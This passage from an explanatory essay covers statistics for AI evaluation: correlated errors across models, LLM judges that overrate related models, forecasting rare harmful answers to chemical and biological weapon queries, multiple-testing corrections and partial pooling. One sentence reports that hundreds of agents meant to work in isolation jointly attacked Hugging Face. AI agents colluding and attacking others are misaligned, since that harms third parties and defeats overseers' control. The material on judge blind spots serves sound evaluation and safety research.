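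Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a more accurate model may be more likely to rule out the absurd options and choose a plausible wrong one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Plausible wrong options can't explain every case, though. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

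To see how such agreement could affect people, they simulated a job market in which language models ranked real résumés and each firm interviewed its top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, roughly the share expected with five or six independent firms. If all firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none.

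These figures overstate the harm, because some of the excluded applicants were probably unsuited to the job. The simulation also ignores that firms keep interviewing until they fill their vacancies. In a second version, where each firm hired one person, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model, because the applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. Firms hired the best applicants when they used the newest models. Those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

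Shared errors also affect monitoring, because the grader in the calculations above would usually be a language model. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. A fleet graded by a model closely related to the deployed one can therefore score well on questions that both models get wrong.

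### Behaviour too rare for the test

The library bug that Bronson describes could occur only if a signal arrived within a window of about a ten-billionth of a second. The chance of that was roughly one in 100 million each time the software handled a certain kind of error, but one overloaded machine could handle 10,000 such errors a second, so it crashed about every three hours. Language models have a similar problem, because test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may answer billions.

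Suppose one query in 10,000 draws a harmful answer half the time, and the others never do. The average rate is one harmful answer in 20,000. A test with 1,000 queries will find no harmful answers 95% of the time, while a service that answers a million such queries a day will give about 50. Repeating the test with the same queries doesn't help much, because there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 don't include a dangerous one, in which case a hundred answers to each will also be harmless.

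Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, propose to forecast what a larger deployment would reveal. For each test query, they estimate the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, which can be far too small to show up in a single answer. Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. (With repeated attempts at benchmark problems, the other end of the distribution mattered most.)

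Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. From the theory of extreme values, Jones and colleagues expect that for large n

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−β)

where C and β are constants. They estimate these from the ten most dangerous queries in the test and extend the curve. For example, suppose the worst 1% of queries have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the worst 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. The number of zeros has shrunk from six to four, a factor of 2/3, and the formula repeats that factor with every tenfold increase in n. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 about 1 in 60.

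The method was tested on queries designed to obtain instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 of these queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, its forecasts of the most dangerous query's probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are the more serious error because they make a model seem safer than it is.

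To measure tiny probabilities with little computation, most of these experiments calculated how likely the model was to produce one particular harmful sentence, which may differ from how likely it is to give useful instructions in any form. The forecasts also depend on users sending the same kinds of queries as the testers did. Extending the curve works only if the most dangerous test queries resemble the still more dangerous ones outside the test. In the invented case above, the 1,000 queries would usually all have a probability of zero, and no curve fitted to them could reveal the one in 10,000 that is different.

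To get the chance of at least one harmful answer among n queries, Jones and colleagues calculate

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for the individual queries. Multiplying them this way treats the answers as independent. Copies of a model that work as agents may influence one another, however: according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for METR, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation joined in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

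## When is the average the right number to decide by?

Suppose a company pays someone $5 to repair each failed request, and its service fails on 2% of a million requests a month. The repairs cost $100,000 a month, whether every server fails 2% of the time or one server in fifty fails every time. The average is the right number for this budget because the cost is proportional to the number of failures. It will also be right next month if the mix of requests stays the same.

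A repair budget should be based on the mean rather than the median, the middle score in the ranking. If nine servers each fail 1% of their requests and a tenth server fails 50%, the median is 1% and the mean is 5.9%, so a budget based on the median would cover about a sixth of the repairs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces software for analysing evaluations, focuses on means partly because they reflect extreme results that medians mask.

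### Less noise and less room for selection

Averages are also less noisy than their parts. If a system succeeds about 80% of the time and each of 50 slices has 100 cases, the standard error is 4 percentage points for a single slice and about 0.6 for the whole. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. With the larger set, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Averaging several answers to the same question also reduces noise. Wang points out that this doesn't change the expected score, whereas a majority vote does.

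Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested how well benchmarks guide decisions about training. Developers often train small models on two candidate datasets, then train a large model on whichever dataset gave the better small model. This works only if the large models would rank in the same order as the small ones. They used existing models of several sizes, trained on 25 datasets, and measured two properties of each benchmark. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few saved versions, also divided by the mean. The ratio of signal to noise correlated at 0.79 with how often the small models' ranking held for the large ones.

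Averaging each model's score over its last few saved versions raised the share of correct rankings on the 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%. Gains on individual tasks were smaller, and the share fell slightly on five of the knowledge tests in the main table, although the text says that all but two tasks improved.

Averaging over tasks had more mixed results. In a comparison using ordinary scores such as accuracy, the 30-task average ranked 77% of pairs correctly. That was better than 10 of the 15 single tasks listed, including GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, which ranked 46% correctly. But ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, reached 93%. The average is therefore a safe choice for a developer who doesn't know which task to trust, but not the best one available. Averaging probably removes some real differences along with the noise, because a dataset that improves coding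 and worsens general knowledge barely changes the average.

Heineman and colleagues also found that 16 of MMLU's 57 subjects ranked models better than the full benchmark did, by 2.6 points. They apparently used the same models to choose the subjects and to test the choice, so part of this gain may be luck. They suggest that noisy subjects may contain more faulty questions. Of the 20 subjects with many known errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio, but chance alone would put about 7 there.

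Finally, an average makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward. If a new model is exactly as good as its predecessor and a developer tests both on 20 independent benchmarks, there is a 40% chance of at least one significant win to advertise. With a single average chosen beforehand, the chance is 2.5%. The developer also has to choose the tasks beforehand, because two reasonable sets of tasks can give very different results. For example, METR (2026) calculated in a later post that leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of them.

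### Which summary fits which decision

Other decisions depend on something an average leaves out.

| Decision | Summary that fits |
|---|---|
| Approve a fleet in which every copy must meet a safety threshold | The worst copy's score, with its margin of error |
| Guarantee a level of service to users | A low quantile of the users' scores |
| Deploy to a customer with a different mix of cases | An average reweighted to the new mix |
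| Forecast behaviour over far more queries than the test had | The upper tail of the probabilities for single queries |
| Allow retries | pass@k, or pass^k if every attempt has to succeed |
| Train several models and keep one | The share of runs above the required score |

Suppose a safety threshold requires every copy to fail less than 1% of the time. A copy that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests in a row, so a tester needs about 300 passes without a failure from each copy, or 30,000 for a fleet of 100. If the tester spreads 300 tests evenly over the whole fleet, each copy gets three, and a copy that fails half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing all of them. Running only 300 tests in total is enough only if the copies are known to behave identically.

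The worst score needs a margin of error because it is partly bad luck. If 50 copies all succeed 90% of the time and each gets 100 tests, the worst will score about 83%. Copies with few tests are the most likely to come last. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007) reanalysed death rates at 152 English hospital trusts in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, after a newspaper had named the trusts with the highest and lowest rates. The rates fitted the pattern that chance predicts, varying more among small trusts than large ones.

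**Guarantees to users.** A guarantee based on a quantile covers only the share of users that the quantile specifies. In the earlier example of sticky routing, 8 of 1,000 users always reached a faulty server that gave acceptable answers 60% of the time instead of 80%. A guarantee for 99% of users could still be set at 80%, but one for 99.5% would have to drop to 60%. A guarantee for every user has to be based on the worst user's score.

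An average can mislead a customer whose mix of tasks differs from the test's. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions and 47% on 1,257 coding questions. The average over all questions is 78%. *HiBayES* considers this an overestimate because most of the questions test reasoning, and its own method puts the overall score at about 65%, midway between the two domains. But weighting the domains equally is also a choice. A customer who uses the model for coding four-fifths of the time should expect 0.8 × 47 + 0.2 × 84, or about 54%, provided that the customer's tasks in each domain resemble the test's.

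**Forecasts beyond the test.** Jones and colleagues separately forecast the probability of a harmful answer to the most dangerous query, the share of queries above a chosen probability, and the chance of at least one harmful answer. In one system described earlier, one query in 10,000 draws a harmful answer half the time. In a second system, every query has a 1 in 20,000 chance of drawing one. Both give the same number of harmful answers on average, so the average is enough for somebody concerned only with that number. But only the first system has queries that an attacker could find and reuse with a 50% success rate.

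**Retries.** The two agents that both averaged 50% had a 50% and a 94% chance of solving a task within four attempts. A test for a dangerous ability should usually report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, because an attacker can retry. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) likewise notes that a single success in k attempts shows a qualitatively different capability from consistent failure.

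If 20% of training runs produce a good model, a developer who trains ten models to choose from has an 89% chance of getting at least one good one. The developer can't calculate this chance from the ten models' mean accuracy.

### What it costs to check every slice

Testing slices of the data separately can produce false alarms. If an analyst tests 50 independent slices at the 5% level and none of them really differs from the rest, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) explains that the expected number of false alarms is the number of tests times the level, so the analyst should expect 2.5 here.

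The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a slice is flagged only if its result is significant at the 0.1% level instead of 5%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses more faults. A test that would detect a fault 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it only 31% of the time at the 0.1% level. Getting back to 80% takes about 2.2 times as many cases in that slice.

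The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices, rather than the chance of having any. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to flag groups of people whom a model treats differently, and sets out the steps. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k × α/m, where α is the permitted share of false alarms, and flags the first k slices.

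With 50 slices and α = 5%, the limits are 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.0004, 0.0021, 0.0028, 0.0039 and 0.03, and all the others are above 0.05. The fourth value is the last one below its limit, which is 0.004, so the procedure flags the four slices with the smallest p-values, including the one at 0.0021, even though that value is slightly above its own limit of 0.002.

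| Rule | What it limits | Slices flagged |
|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05, no correction | False alarms in any one test | 5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false alarms among flagged slices | 4 |
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false alarm | 1 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | The same share as Benjamini–Hochberg, however the tests depend on one another | 0 |

Slices often overlap, for example when one contains all coding tasks and another all tasks from one customer. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that, with large samples, its version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works if the groups don't overlap or if the outcome is pass or fail. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version needs neither condition, but with 50 tests its limits are 4.5 times as strict.

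The number of slices grows quickly when an analyst combines labels. Ten labels with five values each make 50 slices, and pairs of labels add 1,125 more. *SubROC* (2025) therefore searches for unusual subgroups in one part of the data, then uses the other part to test only the subgroups it found, with the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. This leaves fewer tests to correct for, but each test has less data. If the two parts are equal in size, each test's standard error is about 40% larger than it would be with all the data.

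*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) presents a program called Slice Finder. The number of slices it will test isn't set in advance, so it starts with a budget of permitted error and adds to it with each discovery. It tests large slices with large differences early. Because it uses the whole budget on each test, a test that makes no discovery leaves little or nothing for later slices, which tend to be the small ones.

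Splitting the data also leaves few cases in each group. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) divides 1,000 observations among 26 groups in its simulations, or about 38 per group. At a success rate of 80%, the standard error for a group of that size is 6.5 percentage points, before any correction for multiple tests.

### Partial pooling

An analyst with few cases per slice doesn't have to choose between the slice's own noisy score and the overall average. Partial pooling combines the two. Let n be the number of cases in the slice, s² the variance of a single case, and t the standard deviation of the slices' true scores around the overall average. As an estimate of the slice's true score, its own mean has an error variance of s²/n. The overall average has an error variance of t², because that is how far true scores typically lie from it. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives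 the best combination, so the weight on the slice's own mean is

t² / (t² + s²/n)

and the rest goes to the overall average.

Suppose the overall score is 80%, t is 0.05, s² is 0.16, and one slice scores 60%. With 25 cases, s²/n is 0.0064, so the weight on the slice's own score is 0.0025/0.0089, or 28%. The estimate is then 80 − 0.28 × 20, or about 74%. With 400 cases, the weight is 86% and the estimate is about 63%. The slice's score and the overall score get equal weight at s²/t² = 64 cases.

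This pull towards the average is called shrinkage. Over many slices with 25 cases each, the typical error is 8 points if the analyst uses each slice's own score, 5 points if they use the overall average for every slice, and 4.2 points with partial pooling. The analyst estimates t from the data. In this example, the slice scores would have a variance of about 0.0089, and subtracting the 0.0064 due to chance leaves 0.0025, which is t². This estimate is poor when there are only a few slices.

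Hospital statisticians use the same idea. *Quantifying Geographic Variation in Health Care Outcomes in the United States* applies shrinkage to correct for noise in the outcome data of hospitals with few patients.

HiBayES, the AISI software that Luettgau and colleagues describe, applies partial pooling to AI evaluations. It estimates the scores of models, subject areas and single benchmarks together, and pulls each estimate towards the level above. In a comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions, the pooled estimates were close to the plain averages, and ordinary statistical tests found similar differences. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a 1,000-question benchmark's own average 94% of the weight when t is 5 points. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about small evaluations, where pooling matters most.

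A second test came closer. Each model attempted each of 165 agent tasks about ten times. The models solved most tasks either every time or never, so the researchers used a beta-binomial model, which lets each task have its own success rate.

Luettgau and colleagues claim that their method needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates all the scores at once. The claim has some merit. If the slices don't really differ, the estimate of t will be small and the method will pull all their scores close to the average, which removes most false alarms. But this protection requires the model of how slices vary to be roughly right.

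Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is less convincing. It applies when one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. A model that solves 7 of 10 tasks has an interval from roughly 40% to 90%, which contains the interval of a model that solves 800 of 1,000. The two would count as equivalent even though the first was tested on only 10 tasks. Pilditch, also at AISI, uses a safer approach in which the analyst first decides how small a difference has to be to count as negligible.

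Pilditch's program, optstop, uses a hierarchical model to decide when an estimate is precise enough to stop repeating an item or testing a whole set of items. In nine trials with about 200 items and ten attempts each, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the attempts while changing the overall score by at most 2.2 points. These figures don't show whether a small faulty slice would still stand out. Pilditch warns that coarse groupings reach the required precision sooner but may hide differences within them. When the success rate is below 1%, the program multiplies its uncertainty by five so that it doesn't stop before a rare success appears. None of the nine trials had a rate that low, so a separate analysis checks this safeguard.

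An analyst can test whether pooling helps by comparing how well pooled and separate statistical models predict results that weren't used to fit them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial that compared novices who had a language model with novices who had only the internet, fitted its five laboratory tasks both separately and with partial pooling. A pooled model did better in a test of this kind.

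METR's time horizons show that it matters which value estimates are pulled towards. For each AI model, METR fits a curve of how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Until March 2026, a mistake in the method pulled the steepness of every curve towards zero, a value nobody had reason to expect. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. When METR instead pulled the curves towards their average steepness, predictions for unseen families of tasks improved the harder it pulled, and were best when every model had the same steepness. Better predictions on average don't rule out that a single model's curve really is different.

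### How shrinkage can hide a real fault

Suppose the slice that scored 60% on 25 cases is a faulty server whose true success rate is 60%. The 95% interval from its own data runs from 44% to 76%, which excludes the fleet's 80%. After partial pooling, the interval runs from 66% to 83%, which includes the fleet's 80% but not the server's true 60%.

The calculation is reasonable for a slice if nothing else is known about it. Among 50 slices like those in the example, about one would score 60% or lower even if none had a fault. But the formula assumes that, before seeing the scores, we have no reason to expect any slice to differ from the others, and that the slices' true scores follow a single bell curve. The first assumption fails if one server has a new type of chip, and the second fails if a fleet has a few broken servers among many good ones.

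If ten faulty servers share a chip type, the analyst can add chip type as a level in the model. Pooling each server separately towards the fleet's average would give each one an estimate of 74%. The ten servers together have 250 cases, and the formula with the same t gives them an estimate of about 64%. This again works only if somebody recorded the chip type.

The analyst's assumptions, rather than the data, can also determine how strong the pull is. The first HiBayES example starts from the assumption that the spread between subject areas is probably around 0.1 in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), or about 2.5 points for scores near 50%. With thousands of questions, this assumption hardly matters. With only 20 cases in a subject area, a spread of 0.1 would make the area's estimate about 5% its own result and 95% the overall average. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment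 of Large Language Models* (2025) combines partial pooling with imprecise probability, which uses a range of starting assumptions instead of one to show how much the answer depends on that choice. According to its documentation (UK AISI, *HiBayES*), the HiBayES software is for people who have already explored and understood their data.

When broken servers are possible, the model can allow for them explicitly. Suppose one server in 50 is faulty and succeeds 60% of the time, while the others vary around 80% as before. After 25 cases with a score of 60%, the probability that the server is faulty is about 19%. Whether that justifies an investigation depends on the costs. *Audits as Evidence* (2019), which deals with detecting employers who discriminate, derives the rule that an auditor should investigate when the probability exceeds

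cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed case)

If missing a faulty server is nine times as bad as checking a good one, the engineer should further test any server whose probability of a fault is above 10%, including this one. If this server still scores 60% after 400 cases, the probability that it is faulty is about 98%.
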